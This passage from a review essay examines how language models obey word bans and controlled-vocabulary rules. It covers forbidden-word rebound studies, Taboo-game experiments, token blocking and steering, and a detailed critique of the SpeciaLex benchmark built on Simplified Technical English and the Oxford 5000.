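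In another version of the theory, the model fails because its attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier parts of a text, goes more to the forbidden word than to "Do not". That pattern occurred in 90% of failures but also in 93% of successes, so it can't be the cause.

Rana suggests describing a forbidden word indirectly instead of naming it, but did not test this. The results come from one 7-billion-parameter model giving one-word answers. The writer of a ladder notice can replace "hazard" with "danger", whereas a model that has to name the capital of France in one word without "Paris" has no good answer.

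Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, make a stronger claim, that models become more likely to produce a word after an instruction not to mention it. They gave nine open models 5,000 templated prompts, each with a topic, a ban and a stretch of filler text. They then measured the probability that the forbidden word would come next, without having the models write anything. Their main measure of "rebound" is

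log₂ p(word after some filler) − average log₂ p(word after the longest filler),

so a result of 1 means that the word was twice as likely as after the longest filler.

Both measurements in the subtraction are taken with the ban in the prompt, so a positive result shows only that the word was more likely soon after the ban than much later. Presumably the same would happen after "Do mention sheep", since models tend to repeat recent words. Showing that the ban backfired requires a comparison with a prompt that has no ban. Mann and colleagues define such a comparison, but their main results are not based on it. Even by their subtraction measure, GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two largest models they tested, showed little or no rebound.

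They also traced the effect in Llama-3-8B to a few components in the middle layers, while Rana found the decisive changes near the end of Qwen2.5. The two studies intervened on different parts of different models, so the findings don't necessarily contradict each other.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to detect a concept in a model's internal states. The concept was generally easiest to detect when the prompt asked for it, harder when the prompt forbade it, and hardest when the prompt didn't mention it. So a ban leaves a trace of the concept in the model, but usually a weaker one than a request leaves.

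Their evidence that this trace affects the text is weak. Descriptions that Llama-3.1-8B wrote under a ban were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than those it wrote without one (similarity of 0.284 against 0.275). But when the ban was on an unrelated concept, such as flowers, the similarity was even higher, at 0.299.

Ramnauth and Scassellati also report that the ban reduced explicit mentions from 10% to zero. But they excluded rule-breaking outputs from the analysis, and 33 of the 408 outputs are missing from the results for the ban. If all 33 broke the rule, the true rate was about 8%, only slightly below the 10% baseline.

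In the keyword test by Zhan and colleagues, negative wording made models leave the keyword out more often, which is also evidence against a general backfire effect. Naming a word in a ban can evidently make it more likely to appear, but nobody has shown that it usually does.

### Taboo

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a target word without using the related words printed on the card, and the others try to guess it. The forbidden words are the ones a player would naturally use, so their baseline rates are high. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models, Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b, on 194 Italian cards. Descriptions could be up to 30 words long. The prompt banned the listed words and any others with the same root, and a description also failed if it gave away the target word.

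| Model | Compliance without the rule | Compliance with the rule | Forbidden or related word, without the rule | Forbidden or related word, with the rule | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 91.2% | 64.4% | 7.2% | 89% |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | 34.0% | 97.4% | 63.4% | 1.5% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% | 70.1% | 24.7% | 65% |

The models broke the rule in most descriptions when they weren't told about it, so the 97.4% is much better evidence of obedience than a similar score on a ban of rare words would be. The baseline rates of rule-breaking are high partly because each card forbids several words and using any one of them counts as a failure. Long lists of rules are hard for the same reason, since each added rule is another chance to fail.

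A high baseline alone doesn't determine how hard a ban is to obey, though. Qwen2.5 broke 22% of the bans with pressures between 0.6 and 0.8, while Gemma, a smaller model, used a forbidden or related word on only 7% of cards from a similar baseline. The most likely reason is that Gemma had a 30-word description in which to work around the word, while Qwen2.5 had to answer in one word.

Candussio and colleagues conclude that reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, helps it obey the rule. This is plausible, but they applied a repetition penalty only when reasoning was on. Such penalties often cover words in the prompt, which listed the forbidden words, so the penalty may have discouraged those words directly.

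The results also depend on whether related forms count as violations. When prompted, Gemma used the exact form of a forbidden word in 2.6% of descriptions and only a related form in another 4.6%. A checker that looked only for exact forms would have passed nearly two thirds of the descriptions that broke the rule. Candussio and colleagues write that gpt-oss with reasoning broke the rule only with related forms, but their results show exact forms in 1.0% of its descriptions and only related forms in 0.5%.

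*MaXIFE* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, also counts "cats" as a use of "cat". It gives 0.7 points out of 1 to a reply with one forbidden word, which is generous given that the reply broke the rule.

### Blocking and steering

A developer can make a word impossible for a model to write instead of asking the model to avoid it. Models produce text in pieces that are often shorter than a word, and software can set the probability of any piece to zero. Candussio and colleagues first blocked every piece that overlapped with the stem of a forbidden word. This method was crude. When one card forbade the phrase "per la miseria", which contains the Italian for "for" and "the", the software blocked 2,171 pieces. Their second method lets the model finish each word, checks it, and goes back to try again if the word is forbidden.

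Both methods removed nearly all the forbidden words, as they were designed to. A pass under blocking shows that the software works but doesn't measure the model's obedience. Overall compliance reached 98.5% for Gemma with the first method and 96.4% with the second. For gpt-oss with reasoning, it was 92.3% and 87.1%, lower than with a plain prompt, mainly because the model revealed the target word, which the software didn't block. Without reasoning, gpt-oss did this in 17.5% of descriptions under blocking, compared with 3.1% with a plain prompt.

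With longer lists, blocking pieces of words seriously lowers writing quality. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model may write as "cat" plus "atonic". Software that blocks "cat" also blocks every other word that starts with that piece. With 8,000 banned words and phrases, a quality score for stories by Gemma 3 12B fell from 68 to 28 out of 100. Waiting for a complete match and then going back to replace it removed all the banned expressions without lowering quality, but slowed the model by as much as 96%. Developers can also set this second method to allow a word when there is no good alternative, so that an essay about tapestries can still use "tapestry".

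Steering changes the model's internal state instead. Candussio and colleagues looked for an internal pattern for each forbidden word and pushed Gemma's state away from those patterns as it wrote, without mentioning the words in the prompt. Compliance rose from a 34.0% baseline to 55.7%, far below the 91.2% achieved by asking the model to avoid the words. Some of that gain may be spurious, because 45% of the steered descriptions that people read slipped into another language, such as English or French, and an English description is unlikely to contain a forbidden Italian word.

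In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024), steering directions derived from instructions to exclude a word often raised that word's score. Subtracting the direction for including the word worked better.

### Could listeners still guess the word?

A Taboo description can obey every rule and still be useless. Gemma described *semolino* (semolina) as a small drop of liquid, often salty, like a tear. The description contains no forbidden word, but nobody could guess semolina from it.

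Candussio and colleagues asked eight people to guess the target words from the models' descriptions. They got 38% right when the software had blocked forbidden words, 31% with steering and 23% with prompting. The percentages imply only 63, 29 and 64 descriptions, so even the gap between blocking and prompting could be due to chance. Leaked target words may also have made the descriptions written with blocking easier to guess.

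The people did not guess from descriptions written without the rule, so their results can't show how much harder the words became to guess when models obeyed it. The tests with models as guessers give some idea. Gemma had the right word among its ten most likely guesses (judged by the word's first token) for 24.7% of its own unrestricted descriptions, but for only 11.3% of those it wrote under the prompted rule. For gpt-oss with reasoning, the figure fell from 21.6% to 16.5%. Without reasoning, it rose slightly from 17.5% to 18.6%, but gpt-oss without reasoning also obeyed the rule least.

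People were much better than the models at describing words under the same restrictions. Listeners guessed 85% of the targets from people's carefully written descriptions and 95% from spontaneous spoken ones, which the speaker could adjust along the way. But about 18% of the spontaneous descriptions contained a forbidden word or a related form, compared with 2.5% of the careful ones.

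## Building tests from expert word lists

Most of the rules in these tests have no use outside the test, such as requiring a business report to contain 500 given words or a notice to have "gloves" as its fortieth word. A benchmark builder can instead take rules from a lexicon, a curated word list that gives information about each word, such as an approved meaning or the level of reader who should know it. People already use these rules and care whether a text obeys them. An outside authority also sets the rules, so the builder can't quietly change one to make it easier to check.

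Many fields have an authoritative vocabulary. For software engineering, *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) points to ISO 24765, an international vocabulary standard that draws on 141 other standards. SpeciaLex uses the lexicon of Simplified Technical English (STE), a controlled language for technical manuals, and the Oxford 5000, a graded word list for English learners.

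### Simplified Technical English

In 1979 the Association of European Airlines asked aircraft manufacturers to consider a shared form of English for maintenance manuals. Some manufacturers wrote in American English, some in British English, and companies such as Fokker and Aeritalia wrote English as non-native speakers. Many readers weren't native speakers either, since 80% of the airlines came from countries where English wasn't the main language. An industry working group formed in 1983 and released the first guide in 1986. The group's successor, the Simplified Technical English (STE) Maintenance Group, or STEMG, now maintains the standard for ASD, the European aerospace and defence association that owns it. According to STEMG's *About ASD-STE100*, aviation authorities in Europe, the United States and China require STE in official airworthiness directives.

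The standard has 53 writing rules and a dictionary. The dictionary has about 900 approved words and about 1,200 unapproved ones, with suggested alternatives for the unapproved ones. An approved word normally has one meaning and one part of speech. STEMG's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives several examples:

- "Fall" means to move down by the force of gravity, so a pressure can't fall in STE. It has to decrease.
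- "About" means "concerned with", and a writer who means "approximately" has to write "approximately".
- "Check" is only a noun. A mechanic can "do a check" but can't "check the lights".
- "Start" replaces "begin", "commence", "initiate" and "originate".

The vocabulary is open-ended because writers may also use the technical nouns and verbs of their company or industry, which the dictionary doesn't list. Even an unapproved word is acceptable when it is part of a technical term. A program with only the dictionary therefore can't determine whether an unlisted word is a violation or the name of a part. Someone who knows the subject has to decide. STEMG doesn't endorse any of the commercial checking tools.

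The current version is Issue 9, which STEMG released on January 15, 2025. It changed 555 dictionary entries, about a quarter of the total. STEMG plans to release Issue 10 in January 2028.

### The Oxford 5000

The Oxford 5000 is a word list that Oxford University Press makes for English learners and teachers. It gives each word a level from the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), which runs from A1 (beginner) to C2 (most proficient). Its core list, the Oxford 3000, covers levels A1 to B2, and about 2,000 more words cover B2 and C1.

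Oxford University Press's *The Oxford 3000 and the Oxford 5000* gives two criteria for choosing the words on its lists: how often a word occurs in the Oxford English Corpus, a collection of more than two billion words, and how often it occurs in the publisher's own English courses. James Milton, a professor of applied linguistics, advised on the core list, and Paul Nation, another applied linguist, reviewed it.

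The version in SpeciaLex has 5,335 entries. A learner at one level should also know the words of the levels below, so the permitted list grows at each step:

| Level | Words at this level | Words up to this level |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 897 | 897 |
| A2 | 867 | 1,764 |
| B1 | 838 | 2,602 |
| B2 | 1,422 | 4,024 |
| C1 | 1,311 | 5,335 |

The two lexicons have different kinds of authority. STE is a set of rules for writers, and a writer who uses "commence" in a manual breaks one. The Oxford 5000 is advice to learners about which words to study next, so a teacher who puts a B2 word into a story for B1 readers hasn't broken any of the publisher's rules.

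Writers sometimes turn learners' word lists into rules. *Right at My Level* (2026) recounts that Charles Ogden proposed a simplified English of 850 core words in 1930, and every definition in the Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary uses words from the Oxford 3000. But the rule that a story for B1 readers should contain only content words from levels A1 to B1 comes from SpeciaLex, not the list's publisher.

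### How SpeciaLex came together

Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi (2024), in *SpeciaLex*, worked with two representatives of STEMG and one CEFR expert. They chose three types of rule after talking to the experts and looking at earlier research:

- A role rule limits a word to one part of speech, or replaces it with an approved word in an approved part of speech.
- A definition rule limits a word to its approved meaning. In STE, for example, "close" can mean to shut something but not "near".
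- An audience rule limits the content words of a text to those that readers at a given CEFR level should know.

They then turned each type of rule into four tasks. In checking, the model answers yes or no to whether a text obeys the rule. In identification, it names the word or words that break the rule, or picks the right level for a story. In rewriting, it fixes a text that breaks the rule. In open generation, it gets only the rule and a word or topic, and must write a text that obeys the rule.

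| Task | Role | Definition | Role and definition | Audience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | 72 | 64 | – | 115 | 251 |
| Identification | 77 | 69 | – | 108 | 254 |
| Rewriting | 300 | 82 | 67 | 106 | 555 |
| Open generation | 175 | 175 | 175 | 200 | 725 |
| Total | 624 | 390 | 242 | 529 | 1,785 |

The three STE columns contain ten subtasks, one per number. The audience column contains eight, two per number, which brings the total to 18. For checking, rewriting and open generation, one audience subtask requires all the content words to be on the list and the other requires 95%, a threshold from research on reading. For identification, the model must find the words above a given level in one subtask and identify the level of a whole story in the other.

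The paper is inconsistent about which identification scores concern roles and which concern definitions. The table above follows the paper's short overview, with 77 items on roles and 69 on definitions. The full list of subtasks labels subtask 3 as a role task with 69 items but describes it as finding a word with the wrong meaning. It labels subtask 4 as a definition task with 77 items but describes it as finding a word with the wrong part of speech. The printed prompts match the labels, but the item counts match the descriptions. The scores for subtask 3 probably concern roles and those for subtask 4 definitions, though the paper alone isn't enough to be sure.

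Every prompt opens with an instruction, continues with five worked examples, and ends with the item the model has to answer. Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi include examples because people often use chatbots this way and because it requires no further training. They also tried the best model for each lexicon with three examples and with none, and five generally worked best.

### One dictionary entry as a test item

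The STE dictionary lists "abnormality" as unapproved and gives "defect" as the alternative. The entry includes a wrong sentence, "Examine the seal for abnormalities", and a right one, "Examine the seal for defects", which is enough to build a rewriting item. The prompt contains the wrong sentence, the unapproved word and the alternative, with both words labeled as nouns. The model should return the right sentence, and a part-of-speech tagger then checks the target word's part of speech.

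The same entry can also be used for open generation. The prompt would contain only "defect" and "noun", and "Repair the defect before the next flight" would be a good answer. For checking, the entry can supply an item whose answer is yes, because the approved sentence uses "defect" as a noun. An item whose answer is no is harder to get, because "abnormalities" in the wrong sentence is also a noun, so no word is in the wrong role. Someone would have to write a violation, such as "Two engineers defected to a rival company", where it is a verb. The definition tasks need an approved definition of "defect", which this entry doesn't include.

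The printed prompts use "back" more widely, in both checking and identification, for roles and definitions. STE approves it as an adverb that means "to an initial condition". One identification example gives the sentence "Check the condition of the back of the machine", with "adverb" as the approved part of speech and "back" as the answer. A technical writer who knew STE well would find two mistakes in this sentence, because it uses "back" as a noun and "check" as a verb, which STEMG doesn't allow. The answer is unique only because the prompt asks about adverbs.

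"Abnormality" is also one of the easier entries to rewrite. Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi print a sample of 25 entries with alternatives. In ten of them, the alternative has the same part of speech as the original, so the model can usually put the new word where the old one was. In the other fifteen, the part of speech changes, so the rest of the sentence usually has to change too. For example, "Loop the wire around the unit" becomes "Make a loop of wire around the unit", because STE approves "loop" only as a noun. An average over the 300 items for this subtask combines results for simple substitution and for rewriting sentences.

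Some items look faulty. The entry for "factor" gives the verb "cause" as the alternative, but its approved example is "There can be many causes for corrosion", where "causes" is a noun. A model that wrote exactly the approved sentence would presumably fail the part-of-speech check.

The rewriting task for definitions has a bigger problem. Its instruction is to make the given word conform to its approved definition, but its worked examples remove the word. "Omit steps 3 to 5" becomes "Do not do steps 3 thru 5", and the supposed definition of "omit" is the phrase "do not do". This is a rule for replacing a word with a phrase. The judge model, GPT-4, then has to decide whether the given word has its approved meaning in the new sentence. If the given word is still "omit", a perfect answer won't contain it, so the judge will have nothing to assess.

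In the task that combines roles and definitions, the printed prompt swaps two labels, giving "verb" as the definition and the definition as the part of speech. The definitions also belong to the wrong words. In one example, the model has to replace the verb "fit" with "install", and the prompt gives the definition "the relation between two related parts", which is a meaning of the noun "fit" that "install" can't have. The expected answer is "Install the duct", so the model has to ignore part of the stated rule and copy the pattern of the examples.

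The prompt for finding a word with the wrong meaning has a similar slip. Its worked examples contain definitions, but the slot in the test item is for a part of speech. If the experiments used the prompt as printed, the models had to find a misused word without being given its approved meaning. These errors may be in the appendix and not in the tests, so anyone reusing the benchmark should check the released data first.

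### What the experts did and did not supply

The experts helped Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi obtain the lists in machine-readable form, discussed the results with them, and validated the automatic measures. They didn't have to label any words, because the dictionary entries and CEFR levels already existed. By contrast, *SRS-Stories* (2025), which describes a system that writes stories for language learners, found no official graded list for Polish and built one from word frequencies in the Polish Wikipedia. Such a list is useful, but it has no more outside authority than any other rule a benchmark builder invents.

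Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi constructed the test items from expert lists by hand. For unapproved words, the dictionary supplies a wrong sentence and a right one. For approved meanings, the printed entries have only a right one, so the wrong uses must have come from elsewhere. The difference in source shows in the worked examples for checking definitions. The right use of "change" is "The color change shows that the temperature is too high", and the wrong one concerns coins left over from buying a coffee. The right use of "back" is about an engine throttle, and the wrong one is about a man who backed his colleagues. If the test items are similar, a model could score well by detecting which sentences sound like a maintenance manual.

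The audience tasks needed whole stories, which the Oxford 5000 doesn't contain, so Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi took them from TinyStories, a collection of short stories that GPT-4 wrote for a different project. A script matched the words of each story against the Oxford list and sorted the stories into CEFR levels. No language teacher had to agree that a story suited B1 readers, so the only expertise behind these items is in the word list.

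The benchmark also leaves out STE's writing rules. The experts recommended omitting rules on phrasing, such as the one that limits a paragraph to one topic. This keeps the benchmark focused on words, but a model can pass without writing STE. "The seal must be examined for defects" uses "defect" correctly as a noun, but STE doesn't allow passive sentences in procedures. "Commence the check for defects" is an active command and uses both nouns correctly, but STE doesn't allow "commence". A model could still pass with this sentence because each item tests only one dictionary entry, while a writer of manuals has to obey all of them at once.

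The dictionary in SpeciaLex is also two issues out of date. It comes from Issue 7, published in 2017, and Issue 9 is now in force. A 2021 version was already available to human readers, but an embargo on machine-readable copies kept it out of the benchmark. The outdated dictionary has little effect on the test, since the prompts state the rule for each word and a model can follow an outdated rule as well as a current one. It matters more to a company choosing a model for its manuals, because some of the "correct" answers may no longer be correct. In June 2026, STEMG's *ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* still listed benchmarks for STE-compliant writing among the things to develop.

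### Knowing a list and obeying a rule

A model doesn't need to know anything about STE to pass an STE item, because the prompt includes the rule it has to follow. For example, the instruction in the prompt about the seal is to replace "abnormality" with "defect." If the model returns a sentence containing "abnormalities," it has failed to follow that instruction.

The audience prompts are different because they name a level but don't list its words. To write a story for B1 readers, a model must work out which 2,602 words it may use. In the Oxford list, "headache" and "frightened" are B1 words, but "nightmare" is a B2 word. If the model uses "nightmare" in the story, it gets the same score whether it ignored the limit or tried to follow it but misjudged the word's level.

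The printed prompts don't specify which word list the model is supposed to know. They refer to the "CEFR reading framework" and never mention Oxford. The CEFR describes what learners can do at each level, and several organizations have made word lists to go with it. These include the English Vocabulary Profile and CEFR-J, which was made for Japan and supplied the English levels in *SRS-Stories*. A model that had perfectly memorized one of these lists would lose marks wherever that list differs from the Oxford 5000.

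The worked examples do little to solve this. Five short stories contain a few hundred different words at most, far fewer than the B1 list. The examples also make the rule unclear, because the open generation prompts use the same printed stories to illustrate both "exactly 100%" and "exactly 95%" of content words within the level, and no story can satisfy both. Elsewhere, Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi describe the rule as "at least 95%", so a story with 98% of its content words on the list would follow their description but not the prompt that requires "exactly 95%".

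Vasileva rejected a candidate rule about hiding anagrams in a text because checking it would require knowing which rearrangements of letters are English words. The audience tasks would also have failed that standard, because completing and checking them both require a word list that is available to the checker but not to the model.

This design can be reasonably defended because the prompt resembles real use. A teacher who wants a story for a B1 class will probably type "B1" rather than paste in 2,602 words. The teacher also doesn't care whether a hard word got in because the model hasn't learned the list or because it doesn't apply it, but anyone trying to fix the failure needs to know which. If the model hasn't learned the list, supplying it should help. If it has learned the list but doesn't apply it, the fix has to be something else, such as a program that finds the offending words and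 sends the text back.

Research on the CEFR suggests that both problems occur. Benedetto and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing how accurately large language models encode and apply the common European framework*, tested whether five models knew the levels and used that knowledge. The results were often too poor for educational use. The researchers concluded that even when models have some knowledge of the CEFR, it is "not really leveraged" in practical tasks. Evidence is mixed on whether extra information in the prompt helps. *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (2025) cites one study in which details about the CEFR improved the output of small models and another in which they did not. It also leaves open whether "A1" works better than "beginner" in a prompt.

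Rabih, Qwaider and Briscoe (2026), in *Can LLMs Control Readability?*, came closer to testing the effect of supplying words. They had GPT-4o write Arabic essays under five kinds of prompt. For the prompts that supplied vocabulary, GPT-4o first suggested words for the topic and level, and a program discarded those listed at a different level in a graded lexicon of 26,578 Arabic words. The essay had to include the remaining words.

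The researchers compared the essays with reference texts on difficulty, as predicted by a trained model, and on a profile of more than 40 features, mostly of grammar and length. For both comparisons, a similarity of 1 means that the essays changed from level to level just as the reference texts did.

| What the prompt specified | Similarity in predicted difficulty | Similarity in profile |
|---|---|---|
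| No level | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Level only | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Level and words to include | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Sentence structure for the level | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Words and sentence structure | 0.91 | 0.66 |

Naming the level made a large difference, so GPT-4o clearly had some information about what the levels mean. Adding required words improved the match in difficulty but worsened the match in profile. Rabih and colleagues suggest that the model built awkward sentences around those words. In their abstract, they attribute the best results, 0.91 and 0.99, to "lexical constraints", but those figures come from the prompt that specified only sentence structure.

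The experiment doesn't answer the question for SpeciaLex, because a list of words to include, unlike a closed vocabulary, still allows other words. An essay can contain every suggested word and still be full of harder ones. The profile couldn't have detected these, because none of its features counts words above the level.

Other researchers avoid the problem by giving the list to a program and leaving the model a task that doesn't depend on memory. *Exploiting the English Vocabulary Profile for L2 word-level vocabulary assessment with LLMs* (2025) uses this approach to judge the level of a word in a sentence. The English Vocabulary Profile has six entries for "service" as a noun, for example, at three levels. The model picks the listed meaning that fits the sentence, and the program looks up its level. A wrong answer therefore means the model misread the sentence, not that it misremembered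 the list.

One way *SRS-Stories* generates stories is to block unwanted words, as in the Taboo experiments, so that the model can use only words the learner knows or is learning. Blocking prevents failures caused by ignorance, but it also makes it impossible for the model to disobey.

Running the same SpeciaLex prompts with and without the list of permitted words would test whether models failed mainly because they weren't given the list. If so, scores should rise sharply when the prompts include it. This would have been difficult in 2024 because Llama 2, one of the models tested, could process only about 4,000 tokens at once, and the B1 list alone would have taken up most of that. In Arize's test, GPT-5.5 handled lists almost as long as the whole Oxford 5000, so length is no longer an obstacle for current models.

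## Word role and word meaning: when matching strings is not enough

Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi illustrate rules about meaning with "close", which STE approves as a verb that means to shut something. A program that searches for the word can't check this rule:

| Sentence | Contains "close" | Is a verb | Means "shut" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the box. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confirm the close alignment of the parts before assembly. | Yes | No | No |
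| Do not let the two trucks close to less than 10 meters. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stay clear while the door is closing. | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two sentences are worked examples from SpeciaLex. The search finds "close" in the first three sentences, but only the first uses it as STE allows. Checking the part of speech would catch the second sentence but not the third, where "close" is a verb that means to come nearer.

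A word can also have the right meaning but the wrong role. *Automatic Generation of Technical Documentation* gives an example from STE's predecessor, which prohibited "Test the power supply" and required "Do a test on the power supply". Both sentences contain "test" and give the same instruction. STE therefore has separate rules for role and meaning. As *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (2015) quotes them, a writer must use an approved word "only as the part of speech given" and "keep to the approved meaning".

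### A tagger for role and a judge for meaning

SpeciaLex checks a word's role with the part-of-speech tagger in spaCy, a free software library for processing text. A tagger is a statistical model that labels each word in a sentence as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, based on the words around it. The benchmark compares the target word's label with the approved one. If the tagger works properly, it labels "close" as a verb in "Close the box" and as an adjective in "the close alignment".

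SpeciaLex uses GPT-4 as a judge to check meaning. GPT-4 receives a sentence, a word and the word's approved definition, and must answer only YES or NO to whether the sentence uses the word in that sense. Tasks that combine role and meaning use both checkers.

Neither checker compares a rewritten sentence with the original. In one worked example, the model has to replace "bump" with the verb "hit" in "The fueling hose must not bump the edge of the tank". Suppose a model drops the "not" and writes "The fueling hose must hit the edge of the tank". The tagger finds that "hit" is a verb, so the sentence passes. If GPT-4 had to judge the meaning of "hit", it would presumably answer YES, because the word means "strike" here. But the sentence now requires what the original prohibited. A third check could compare the content of the two sentences, but SpeciaLex doesn't have one.

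The script can also reject correct answers if the tagger's labels differ from those in the word list. The printed samples from the STE lexicon list "two" as a noun and "can" as a verb, while spaCy normally labels "two" as a number and "can" as an auxiliary. Unless the script converts these labels, it will reject "You must see two marks on the stand", although this is the dictionary's approved sentence.

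### What the models of 2024 scored

The table shows five of the 15 models that Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi tested on the STE tasks. For checking and identification, the score is the share of answers that exactly match the key. For rewriting and open generation, it is the share of sentences that pass the tagger, the judge or both.

| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 70B | Llama 2 7B | BLOOM 7B |
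|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking, role | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Checking, definition | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Identification, role (probably) | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Identification, definition (probably) | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Rewriting, role | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Rewriting, definition | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
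| Rewriting, both | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Open generation, role | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Open generation, definition | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Open generation, both | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.25 |

GPT-4o has the best average. The paper puts GPT-3.5 Turbo second with 0.78 and Llama 3 70B third with 0.76, but each model's ten printed scores average 0.75. Scores this close support the paper's conclusion that open models were a reasonable alternative to commercial ones for these tasks, at least to those other than GPT-4o.

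Most models could not tell whether a word was in its approved role. On the first checking task, 13 of the 15 scored between 0.38 and 0.56. If half the answers were YES, a model that guessed on all 72 items would average 0.50 and usually score between about 0.38 and 0.62. Five models scored exactly 0.50, which suggests that they gave the same answer every time. Only GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B clearly did better than chance.

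GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance at deciding whether a word was in the wrong role, yet it could usually name the misused word in the identification task. This is probably because the identification prompt reveals that the sentence contains an error, so the model only has to pick the most suspicious word. The checking score is therefore more relevant to a company that wants a model to proofread its manuals, since a proofreader isn't told in advance which sentences are wrong.

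The stronger models were better at checking definitions than roles. Command R, an open model with 105 billion parameters, scored 0.89 on definitions and 0.53 on roles. This may be because the everyday sentences that illustrate wrong meanings are easy to spot.

Some very low scores probably have little to do with vocabulary. On checking definitions, Llama 2 70B scored 0.13 and OLMO 1B scored 0.05, although random answers would have scored around 0.50. The scoring requires an exact match, so these models most likely wrote something other than a bare YES or NO.

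No one appears to have published a rerun of these tasks on newer models. The scores therefore show what models could do more than two years ago and are little help in choosing a model now.

### Why rewriting scored below open generation

Eleven of the 15 models averaged higher on open generation than on rewriting, although Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi describe open generation as the more challenging task because the model gets no incorrect sentence to work from. GPT-4o averaged 0.94 on open generation and 0.62 on rewriting.

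The cause of this gap has not been established, because no experiment varied one feature of the tasks at a time. One plausible cause is that open generation lets the model choose any sentence in which the word fits, and for some words almost every such sentence would pass. "Device" is always a noun and "inflate" is always a verb, so a model that ignored the stated part of speech would still get it right. As with forbidden words, the pass rate means little without a baseline. Testers could get one by asking for a sentence with the same word but leaving out the part of speech and the definition.

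A model that rewrites a sentence has to fit the approved word into it, which is hardest when the part of speech changes. For example, the noun "time" has to replace the verb "elapse" in "Check that 30 seconds have elapsed between starts", and the expected answer is "Make sure that the time between starts is a minimum of 30 seconds". If such changes cause the failures, scores should be much lower on these items than on simple substitutions, but the paper doesn't report separate scores for the two groups.

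Checking errors are another plausible cause, and the scores show several signs of them. In rewriting for definitions, a correct answer removes the word that the judge may have been asked about, so the scoring could even have rewarded models for changing nothing. If a model returns "Omit steps 3 to 5" unchanged, "omit" is still there and still means "do not do", so the judge could reasonably answer YES. That would help explain why Llama 2 7B and BLOOM 7B, two of the weaker models, scored 0.67 on this task and GPT-4o only 0.62. Running the original sentences through the judge would show how many points a model can get by changing nothing.

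The ranking for the rewriting task that combines role and definition is even stranger. BLOOM 7B came first of all 15 models with 0.69, well ahead of GPT-4o with 0.48. When the models wrote their own sentences under the same two kinds of rule, BLOOM 7B scored 0.25 and GPT-4o 0.94. It is hard to believe that BLOOM 7B was really the best model at rewriting sentences and among the worst at writing new ones. The swapped labels in the rewriting prompt may have hurt models that followed the instructions closely.

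Rewriting for roles doesn't involve the judge, but its scores are also puzzling. Llama 2 70B scored 0.27, while Llama 2 7B scored 0.70. Command R and Llama 3 70B also scored below 0.30. All three large models scored at least 0.85 on open generation with the same tagger, so the tagger could handle their sentences in general, and something about the rewriting task must have caused the low scores.

Inflected words may be part of the explanation. The paper doesn't specify whether the script looks for the exact approved word or for all its forms. If it looks only for the exact word, "Examine the seal for defects" fails because the approved word is "defect". In the paper's sample of replacements, nine of the 25 approved sentences contain the approved word only in an inflected form, such as "decreases" or "grounded". Open generation would mostly avoid this problem, because all five worked examples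 for that task use the dictionary form and models tend to copy such patterns. But inflection alone doesn't explain why the smaller Llama 2 did so much better than the larger one.

The results for Llama 3 8B support the same conclusion. Its four lowest scores, between 0.03 and 0.17, are on the four tasks that use the tagger. It scored 0.03 on writing a sentence with a word in a given role, which is implausibly low given that the older Llama 2 7B scored 0.83. The cause was probably the format of Llama 3's replies or the way the script processed them.

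GPT-4o's scores of 0.62 and 0.48 are therefore poor evidence that it failed to follow the rules about half the time. Its 0.75 on roles is more credible because the prompt for that task makes sense, but some of the failures could still come from the tagger or faulty items. Technical writers could check this directly by grading a sample of the rewritten sentences without seeing the automatic scores. Until then, a better model might not score higher, because an accurate rewrite could fail for the same reasons.

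### How reliable are judge models?

One task in SpeciaLex also happens to test the benchmark's own judge. In the definition-checking task, the model gets a word, its approved definition and a sentence, and answers almost the same question as the judge. GPT-4o got 94% right, or about 60 of 64. The judge was GPT-4, not GPT-4o, and its prompt had no worked examples, but its error rate was probably similar. If so, the gap between GPT-4o (0.97) and Llama 3 70B (0.93) on writing with approved definitions is too small to mean much.

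The errors technical writers make are also subtler than those in the printed examples. A judge can easily tell moving a throttle back from backing one's colleagues, but "The pressure falls" is harder to catch because it breaks STE's rule for "fall" and still sounds natural. The paper doesn't report how often GPT-4 agreed with the experts who validated the automatic measures. By comparison, Ren and colleagues reported 97% agreement between human experts and the program that checks LexInstructEval.

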